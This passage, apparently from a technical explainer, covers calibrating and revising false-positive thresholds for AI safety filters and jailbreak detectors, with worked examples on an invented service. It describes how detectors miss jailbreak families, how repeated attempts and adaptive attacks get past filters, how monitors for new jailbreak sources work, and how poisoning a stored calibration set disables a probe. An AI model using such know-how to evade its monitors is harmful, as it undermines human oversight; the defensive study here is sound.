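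Chance explains little of this. With only 200 calibration prompts, an unlucky threshold could flag up to about 9% of new prompts from the same source, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, the FPRs were lower than with the Dolly threshold, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

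Part of the gap arises because MTK's reference prompts and the linear probe's training data both include other Dolly prompts. These detectors therefore give Dolly low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use Dolly as a reference, and they also exceeded the budget on all four models.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger failure in a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. The calibrated threshold raised no alerts on 192 legitimate cases for either of two models, Luna and Sol. If new cases came from the same population, that result would put the FPR below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. On legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%). Templates and formats changed together, so the test can't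 show which caused the false alarms.

Calibrating on real traffic is the obvious remedy. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's thresholds on ToxicChat, it flagged between 3.2% and 5.4% of held-out ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

But the corrected thresholds catch fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On Mistral, GradSafe's rate fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. The Dolly thresholds achieved the higher rates only by also flagging roughly a quarter to a third of real users' benign prompts.

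### Detection can jump as the threshold moves

Real attacks often come in families built from one template, and their prompts can have nearly identical scores. If the threshold rises from just below those scores to just above them, the filter goes from catching almost the whole family to catching almost none of it. Some of the earlier calculations for the invented filter did not allow for such sudden drops, because they assumed that its detection rate falls smoothly as the threshold rises.

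SAA, one of the twelve families, consists of 500 prompts that share an underlying request and differ mainly in an added string of text. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of them at a measured FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Those two FPRs differ by 11 of the 500 benign test prompts.

AUROC gives no warning of such a jump. If benign and harmful scores both followed bell curves with the same spread, AUROC would determine the detection rate at every FPR:

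detection rate = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 was 0.942, for which the formula gives 73% detection at an FPR of 5.4% and 79% at 7.6%. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918, for which the formula gives 55% detection at the measured FPR of 3.2%, but MTK detected 0.2%. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found that, for several families with a high AUROC, the bell curves predicted much better detection than was measured.

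A jump this steep makes the detection rate depend on which prompts happen to be in the calibration sample. With 200 calibration prompts, the true FPR of a threshold meant to flag 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Two operators could follow the same procedure with different samples, and one might catch every SAA prompt while the other missed most of them. Small changes in the threshold would not have fixed the miss on Llama-3, however.

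Detection was much worse at an FPR budget of 1%. These are the results for Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

| Detector on Llama-3 | Average AUROC | Average detection, 5% budget | Average detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

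The linear probe's 41.6% was the highest average any of the internal detectors reached on any model at the 1% budget. On Mistral, MTK's detection of SAA fell from 100% at the 5% budget to 0.2% at the 1% budget. The study did not test budgets below 1%.

Giving a detector examples of an attack it misses can help it catch that attack but can also make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

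Results also depended on the random draw of the reference set. With the same test prompts, MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. Out of about 50 random seeds for each model, the seeds in MTK's public release had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. An operator who builds its own reference set should therefore expect somewhat worse results.

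Combining different kinds of detector may be safer. Windowed perplexity had an average AUROC below 0.6 on every model, yet it caught all the SAA prompts on three of the four models at the 1% FPR budget. But the two detectors would have to share that budget, because each adds its own false flags.

For the invented filter, detection falls from 90% at threshold 2 to 78% at threshold 3. Detection may have fallen slightly for every attack family, or the whole drop may come from one family that makes up 12% of the test attacks and scores entirely between 2 and 3. Threshold 3 would then miss that family completely. The operator can find out which happened by plotting each family's detection rate at thresholds just above and below the planned one.

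### A new form can lie off the difficulty scale

Extrapolating from easier to harder cases assumes that new requests differ from the measured ones only in difficulty. But a request can be easy by every measure the operator uses and still get a high score because of some other property, such as its length.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on ordinary coding requests padded with entire code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe design flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts, 6.0% of short hard negatives and 82.1% of the long coding requests. This design adds up the highest values that any tokens reach, so a longer text has more chances to score high. By topic, the long requests belong in the everyday stratum, so a line through strata ranked by topic would have predicted almost no flags.

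A more standard probe had the opposite problem. It flagged none of the long ordinary prompts but missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Training the same type of probe on long prompts lowered the miss rate to 1.3%, with an FPR of 1.2%, but training cost 22 times as much. The team also found probe designs that handled long prompts fairly well after training only on short ones.

New kinds of attack cause a similar problem, and Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested whether a monitor could at least recognise them as new. They call an attack method applied to a particular model a *source*. With eleven methods and four models, they ran 330 configurations, each of which hid one source and calibrated the monitor on the others. Their main monitor, Persist-3, works as follows:

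1. For each attack prompt, measure how far the model's activations lie from those typical of each known source.
2. Convert each distance to a p-value, p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration prompts from that source.
3. For each known source, average −ln p over the last ten prompts. A high average means that the source explains those prompts badly.
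4. Take the lowest average, which belongs to the known source that fits best. Raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

A second monitor, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of the last few prompts. The researchers tested both monitors on streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the hidden source after the first 500. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that came from a single known source.

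Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the new source's distance from the nearest known one. This is unsurprising, because the researchers calculated that distance from the same evidence that sets off the alarm. They also prove that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no monitor that relies on those p-values can tell the two apart, however many prompts it reads.

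Adding a monitor to an existing filter still helped. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2, the MTK filter alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the Persist-3 monitor raised this to 47.1%, and adding SR-DKW instead raised it to 49.7%. For the Prompt Guard 2 filter, the rate rose from 30.4% to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW. After an alarm, the monitor escalated every later prompt in the stream. Each 100 additional escalations stopped five to eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These figures assume that escalation always prevents the harmful reply.

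The test streams contained only attacks, but real traffic is almost entirely benign. Only about 4% of the invented filter's flags at threshold 2 are true positives, so a window of ten flagged exchanges would usually contain no attacks. The monitor would mostly be comparing false positives with known attacks.

An operator could instead apply the same idea to benign requests by measuring how far each one is from every known stratum. If a request is far from all of them, the FPR for requests like it is unknown, and the operator should have similar cases labelled rather than assume that the nearest stratum's rate applies. This would work poorly for the adversarial stratum because, with 12 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 7.7%, so no single request could look very unusual.

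### The same text can be harmless or harmful

A filter that reads only text gives identical texts the same score, so any threshold flags either everyone who sends a given text or no one. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive guardrails, gives a mild example: "What documents are needed to verify someone's identity?" A notary might ask this before a signing, and so might someone planning to impersonate another person.

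Suppose 99 researchers and one attacker send the invented service the same question about growing a virus. The filter either flags all 99 researchers or misses the attacker. If a missed attack is as bad as 99 false flags, the two outcomes are equally bad. More calibration data would not help, because the text doesn't show who the attacker is.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real questions from a public security forum for *Same Request, Different Boundary*. Three cybersecurity experts agreed on a class for each question: 50 benign, 50 high-risk, and 50 ambiguous. Requests were ambiguous if they had both legitimate and harmful uses or if it was unclear whether the person had authorisation. The equal numbers were a design choice, so they don't show how common ambiguous requests are.

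Eight language models fully complied with 75.3% of the ambiguous requests when asked directly, but with only 57.8% when the conversation already contained refusals of the same request. They complied with benign requests in 397 of 400 cases even after earlier refusals. The earlier refusals contained no information about who was asking, yet they lowered compliance with the ambiguous requests by 17.5 percentage points.

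Labelling such a request benign or harmful means guessing who sent it, so these cases belong in the separate borderline stratum. Someone still has to decide how many of them the filter should flag.

Better training can help when texts are similar but not identical. *The Entanglement Wall* paired 450 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. Language models wrote the pairs, and a person reviewed and labelled them. The study trained simple probes for five language models on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and set thresholds meant to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes flagged 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 68.6% to 98.6% of their harmless counterparts. At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so XSTest did not reveal the problem.

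Choosing new thresholds using the matched pairs didn't solve the problem, as the average of the FPR and the miss rate was still between 22.9% and 32.9%. Other types of classifier trained on the same ordinary prompts flagged at most 21.4% of the harmless prompts in the pairs, but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests.

Training on labelled pairs worked much better, reducing the average error on held-out pairs to between 3.6% and 11.4% for the three language models tested this way. The models' activations therefore contained information that distinguished the two kinds of request, but the original probes had not learned to use it. This is why hard negatives are valuable training data. However, even a perfect probe could only classify requests as written, and could not check whether someone who claims to be authorised really is.

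Checking that requires information from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes ID checks, institutional affiliations and government-issued certifications, because users can easily make up what they write in a chat. Suppose 90 of the 99 researchers in the invented example have verified accounts and the attacker doesn't. If the filter flags the question only when an unverified account asks it, it catches the attacker and wrongly flags 9 researchers instead of 99. It can still wrongly flag legitimate users who can't get verified and miss attackers who gain access to a verified account.

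Another approach is to judge the reply instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades each reply on whether it breaks the content policy and, if it doesn't, on how useful it is. A model can then answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out dangerous operational details. An output filter would have less reason to flag such an answer, whoever asked for it. This doesn't help a professional who needs those details, because they would be just as useful to an attacker.

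### Attackers respond to the filter

Operators measure a filter's detection rate on attacks they have already collected. People who want harmful help can see when the filter blocks them and try something different, so future attacks will tend to include more of what it misses. The measured rate may therefore be far too high for future attacks, even if it is accurate for past ones.

Attackers benefit from repeated attempts even if they learn nothing from them. If the invented filter caught or missed each attempt independently, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once at threshold 2 and a 92% chance at threshold 3.

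Those ten attempts would also produce about nine flags at threshold 2, while ten hard benign requests from a biologist would produce about one. Counting flags by account therefore separates the attacker from the biologist much better than judging each exchange alone, though an attacker can open more than one account.

Attacks can change enough to weaken a detector even when attackers aren't responding to it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or write prompts to get around it. Tehabsim and colleagues made a similar assumption and used only published attacks. Both sets of results therefore probably overstate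 how well a filter would work against attackers who study it.

Retraining can keep up with gradual change. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as labels. At an FPR of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% with no new human labels after the first month. This worked about as well as weekly retraining with human labels.

The method depends on new jailbreaks resembling earlier ones. If the detector labels a completely new kind of attack as benign, that wrong label goes into its own training data. To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions already known to be harmful. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds that the retrained detector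 missed.

Neither system is guaranteed to stop a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the filter, and they cite an argument that preventing such attacks may be impossible. An operator should therefore record when it measured its detection rates, update them with new red-team results, and expect them to fall between updates.

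### Whether FPR estimates hold if benign users change slowly

FPR estimates may seem safe from this problem because they depend only on benign cases. Most benign users aren't trying to get past the filter, so they have little reason to change how they write. If their requests change slowly, a threshold that flags 0.1% of this month's benign traffic should flag about 0.1% of next month's, whatever attackers do.

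Some evidence supports this argument. Piet and colleagues tracked both error rates of their fixed detector over time, and the deterioration they report is in missed attacks. The fairly good transfer between ToxicChat and WildChat also suggests that a threshold based on one group of real users can roughly suit another. However, the benign queries in *JailbreaksOverTime* came mainly from WildChat, so they don't show what happens when a service gains a new kind of user.

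Slow change can preserve an FPR estimate only if it was accurate to begin with. The Dolly thresholds were wrong from the start because Dolly's curated instructions never resembled what real users wrote, so slow change could not have prevented their failure. The argument therefore works only for operators who calibrate on their own traffic or something very close to it.

It is also weaker for hard negatives than for benign traffic as a whole. If a pharmaceutical company joined the invented service and doubled the number of hard exchanges to 1,800 a day, the filter would raise about 108 more false flags a day at threshold 2. Twice as many hard benign requests would be blocked, but the overall FPR would rise only from 0.045% to 0.056%, still well within a 0.1% budget. The number of blocked requests would rise further if the new customer's questions were harder than the existing ones.

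The operator's own changes can also alter the FPR suddenly. Retraining a filter to catch a new attack changes its scores for benign requests, as happened with Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Updating the main model can also change these scores if the filter reads that model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced the main model but kept the同 probe, test prompts and threshold, which had been set for a 1% FPR. The FPR at least doubled in ten of 18 tests, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, the FPR fell by about 95%, but detection also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

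AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests, so a check on ranking would have missed the problem. For example, suppose benign scores are normally distributed and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to about 3.4%, but AUROC stays the same because harmful and benign scores rise by the same amount.

To correct this, Shire and Kim keep the benign calibration prompts, rescore them after each update and recompute the threshold. In the nine tests where they report this result, the method brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without new labels. But an operator who stores only everyday prompts will restore the FPR only on everyday prompts, so the stored set also needs hard and adversarial negatives.

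Operators also need to protect the stored set from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the recomputed threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The FPR on benign prompts would look excellent after such a change, so operators should check detection on a separate set of known attacks before using the new threshold.

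## Testing a threshold on live traffic and revising it

A calibration set may lack kinds of request that a service regularly receives, so the operator should test a threshold on live traffic before enforcing it, and repeat the test at intervals. The procedure is:

1. Run the filter in shadow, so that it scores traffic without acting on it.
2. Label random samples of exchanges above and below the threshold, and record each exchange's chance of selection.
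3. Collect appeals and reports from people whom the live filter refused.
4. Update the estimate for each stratum.
5. Apply a decision rule written before the test began.

### Running the filter in shadow

The operator should save every score, not just the flags, so that one run can test any number of thresholds. The run should also cover normal variation in who uses the service. Anthropic's month-long shadow test, which gave the 0.05% flag rate, ran through Christmas, when fewer scientists may have been at work.

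If an older filter is already refusing requests, the new filter receives those refusals instead of the model's answers. If the new filter scores the whole exchange, it may then give a lower score than it would have given with the full answer.

A shadow run also can't show how people react to being flagged. Someone who is refused may rephrase the request, so one mistaken flag can lead to others. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the model's safety checks cover files, search results and memory as well as the latest message. A user who switches back to Fable 5 after a flag may be flagged again because the original request is still in the conversation. The operator should therefore count flagged conversations and people as well as flagged exchanges.

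### Sampling flags and near misses

Labelling a random sample of flags gives an estimate of how many are false. At threshold 3, the invented filter flags about 165 exchanges a day. If 181 of 200 sampled flags are benign, about 149 of the daily flags are false. Labellers shouldn't see the scores, because knowing that the filter flagged an exchange could make them more likely to call it harmful.

A sample from just below the threshold shows how many extra false flags a lower threshold would cause. It is less useful for finding missed attacks. On the invented service, roughly 300 exchanges a day score between 2 and 3, and only two or three of them are attacks. Attacks that score far below the threshold won't appear in the sample, so the operator still needs red-team tests to estimate the detection rate.

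Operators usually label a larger share of exchanges near the threshold than elsewhere, and they have to correct for this. An exchange with a chance π of selection stands for 1/π exchanges in traffic, so

FPR = (sum of 1/π over flagged negatives) / (sum of 1/π over all negatives)

Every negative needs some chance of selection, including those with very low scores.

### Appeals and who makes them

Appeals are an easy source of hard benign cases, because the user has already found the case and can often explain why the request was legitimate. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks through a feedback button. OpenAI takes reports through a feedback command in its coding tool, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

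Public complaints can expose obvious mistakes too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" moved a user from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared. One such case proves that an error occurred but doesn't show how common such errors are. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes correct flags.

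Some groups appeal wrong refusals much more often than others. Suppose that business customers of the invented service appeal 20% of wrong refusals and students appeal 2%. If businesses file 40 appeals and students file 10, the service has wrongly refused businesses about 200 times and students about 500 times. Students therefore suffer most of the errors even though they file only a fifth of the appeals. The operator can estimate each group's appeal rate by checking how many of the false flags in its random sample led to an appeal. Adjusting for these rates gives only a rough estimate when appeals are rare, because each student appeal here stands for about 50 wrong refusals.

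No correction works for people who can't appeal. Users can't contest an intervention they can't see, such as Anthropic's original plan to weaken Fable 5's answers on some AI research without telling them. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic dropped the policy a day after the model's release. People who run automated tasks may also appeal less often. When the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flag an action, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review it, but a task sent through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

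Attackers can appeal too, so someone has to label each appealed case independently. If several appeals involve the same kind of request, the operator can search ordinary traffic for similar requests and label a random sample of them. The appealed cases themselves can be added to the training data or to a list of known mistakes to recheck, but they can't be used to calculate the FPR.

### One round on the invented service

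The operator should write its decision rule before seeing the results. If it checks the figures every day and stops when they look good, it will tend to choose thresholds that did well partly by chance. The rule should name the candidate thresholds, the end date, the number of labels and what happens if no candidate passes. The rule can allow an emergency change after a new attack, as long as the operator measures the FPR again afterwards.

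Suppose the hypothetical service starts cautiously, refusing only exchanges that score above 3, and tests threshold 2 in shadow mode for ten days. It then chooses the threshold with the lower weighted sum of error rates, with the same weights as in the earlier comparison.

The operator labels 1 in 25 exchanges that score above 2, and 1 in 50 of the other exchanges that its biology search finds. That means reading about 2,300 exchanges, which yield 30 adversarial negatives:

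| Score (invented) | Chance of selection | Adversarial negatives found | Estimated total in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 1 in 25 | 10 | 250 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 in 25 | 11 | 275 |
| Below 2 | 1 in 50 | 9 | 450 |

Appeals add 18 cases, all of which scored above 3 because only people refused by the live filter can appeal. The adversarial stratum now has 60 labelled cases: 12 original cases, 30 from the new samples and 18 from appeals.

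In the new samples, the adversarial FPR is 525/975 (54%) at threshold 2 and 250/975 (26%) at threshold 3. The operator averages these with the original estimates on the logit scale, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and leaves out the appeals. The other strata's estimates stay the same here to keep the arithmetic short.

| Adversarial cases used (invented) | FPR at threshold 2 | FPR at threshold 3 | Weighted sums at 2 and 3 | Choice |
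|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 12 | 42% (15% to 72%) | 25% (5% to 57%) | 2.69%, 2.89% | 2 |
| 42, correctly weighted | 50% (34% to 66%) | 25% (15% to 40%) | 2.97%, 2.90% | 3 |
| All 60, treated as random | 73% (60% to 84%) | 52% (38% to 65%) | 3.77%, 3.79% | 2 |

The correctly weighted data nearly halve the width of the 95% interval at threshold 2 and change the choice to threshold 3 by a small margin. Threshold 3 is the better choice if more than about 22% of adversarial negatives score between 2 and 3. The best estimate of that share is 25%, with an interval of roughly 15% to 40%. The rule still gives a decision, and the service keeps its current threshold. An operator that also capped the hard stratum at 10% would choose threshold 3 anyway.

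Treating all 60 cases as a random sample would double the estimated FPR at threshold 3 and lead back to choosing threshold 2. The error wouldn't be apparent from the intervals, which would be narrow and, at threshold 2, would exclude the better estimate of 50%. If all 48 new cases had come from flags at threshold 2, this method would give an FPR of 53/60, or 88%, no matter how rarely the filter flagged adversarial negatives.

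### Recalibrating after an update

Retraining a filter can change what its scores mean, so a threshold of 3 on the old version may correspond to 2.6 or 3.5 on the new one. In July 2026, Berlin published a method that gives scores the same meaning in every version. Berlin works for Cisco AI Defense, part of a company that sells security products. The method works as follows:

1. Score a set of benign cases with the new version and sort them from highest to lowest.
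2. Estimate the FPR at each score from its rank. For the kth highest of n scores, the estimate is (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), which corrects a small bias in k/n.
3. Draw straight lines between these points to cover the scores in between.
4. Convert every score to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%.

A service that refuses everything scoring above 0.5 can then keep that rule when the filter changes. The saved conversion takes up less than 200 kilobytes, whether the calibration set has 1,000 cases or 10 million.

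Berlin fitted the conversion to 59,706 legitimate card transactions and tested it on 139,315 others:

| Target FPR | Measured FPR | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% |

These errors are smaller than an operator should expect. Only about 60 of the fitted transactions lie above the 0.1% point and about six above the 0.01% point, so sampling error alone can typically cause errors of up to about 26% at the first point and 82% at the second.

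The test also used a single version of one fraud detector, so it doesn't show whether the FPR stays constant across versions. Berlin reports that 24 of the fitted transactions shared the highest score. No threshold could separate them, so the lowest possible FPR above zero on those data would be 0.04%, which is hard to reconcile with the result at 0.01%.

The operator of a large service can recalibrate its overall FPR on unlabelled traffic, because almost all of that traffic is benign. On the invented service at threshold 3, about 16 of the 165 daily flags are attacks, so counting every flag as false would overstate the FPR by only about 10%. Recalibrating this way corrects the overall FPR but may not correct the rates for hard and adversarial negatives, so the operator still has to rescore its stored cases from those strata.

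Running both versions in shadow mode on the same traffic reduces the labeling needed to compare them. Exchanges that both versions flag, or that neither flags, don't affect the difference between their false positive rates, so the operator needs to label only a sample of the exchanges on which the versions disagree.

### When no threshold is defensible

At threshold 3, the invented filter still flags a quarter of adversarial negatives and misses 22% of attacks. If neither error rate is acceptable, no threshold will solve the problem, but the operator can make false flags less harmful or use information from outside the text.

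An operator can send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic hands many requests flagged on Fable 5 to its Opus models, and OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. Under the earlier rule for weighing errors, if a missed attack is as bad as 99 wrongful refusals, the operator should refuse requests with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If wrongly switching a request to the weaker model is only a tenth as bad as wrongly refusing it, the threshold for switching falls to 0.1%.

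The weaker model may still be inadequate for specialist work. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology filter blocks before any answer appears, though not for such blocks in cybersecurity. The company says it charges in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, but it doesn't give those rates.

Human review can be practical when flags are rare. At five minutes each, the 466 exchanges that the invented filter flags each day at threshold 2 would take about 39 hours to review. But the user would have to wait, and some customers don't allow the operator to read their data.

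A second classifier is faster, but it helps with hard benign cases only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues' final system averages the two classifiers' scores on the logit scale, with a weight of 0.55 on the first-stage probe and 0.45 on the external classifier. A very high probe score can therefore still lead to a refusal when the external classifier is unsure.

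Verified access uses information about who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, offers security professionals three levels of access with less blocking. Applicants describe their work, verify their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, and Anthropic is more cautious when reviewing organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By default, the programme requires human review of automated flags.

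Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent for security work, first called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now OpenAI's Daybreak Access.

Anthropic warns that users approved through verification may still be blocked when doing permitted security work, so the operator should measure their FPR separately. Moving professionals into their own group also removes many hard negatives from the general traffic, so the general FPR can fall even if the filter hasn't improved.

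Operators can also make safeguards stricter for particular users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that it trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more conservatively for people flagged as potentially high risk. Someone flagged by mistake could then have more legitimate requests refused. For its earlier cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, partly because verification doesn't suit everyone.

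### What a threshold report should state

Announcements about false positives are often hard to interpret because they don't clearly define what counts as one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, says new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives". It also describes this as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool, a count that would include correct interventions. Part of the drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the filter now allows some requests it used to block on purpose.

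The biology figures have a similar problem. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. In September, it reported 85% fewer flags on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower group. Neither description gives the FPR before or after the change. Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5.1 adds that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, but it doesn't give rates either.

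A useful report would give enough detail for someone else to check the choice of threshold:

| What to state | Entry for the invented service |
|---|---|
| Which requests count as negatives | Harmless biology questions, including those in jailbreak templates, with borderline cases counted separately |
| Filter version, what it scores and the threshold | Version 1, whole exchanges, 3 |
| What happens after a flag | Refusal, with a notice and a way to appeal |
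| Decision rule and when it was set | Lower weighted sum of errors at 2 or 3, set before the shadow run |
| Dates and flag rate | Ten days, about 165 flags per million exchanges |
| FPR in each stratum, with intervals | For example, hard 5% (2.4% to 9.0%) and adversarial 25% (15% to 40%) |
| How the operator found the cases | For adversarial cases, 12 original and 30 from weighted samples, with 18 appeals left out |
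| Detection rate, with the attacks used and the test date | 78% on the original test attacks, with no adaptive attacks tested |
| Who may be missing | People who can't appeal, and biology requests that the topic search missed |
| What will trigger a new test | A new filter or main model, a large new customer, or a new kind of attack |
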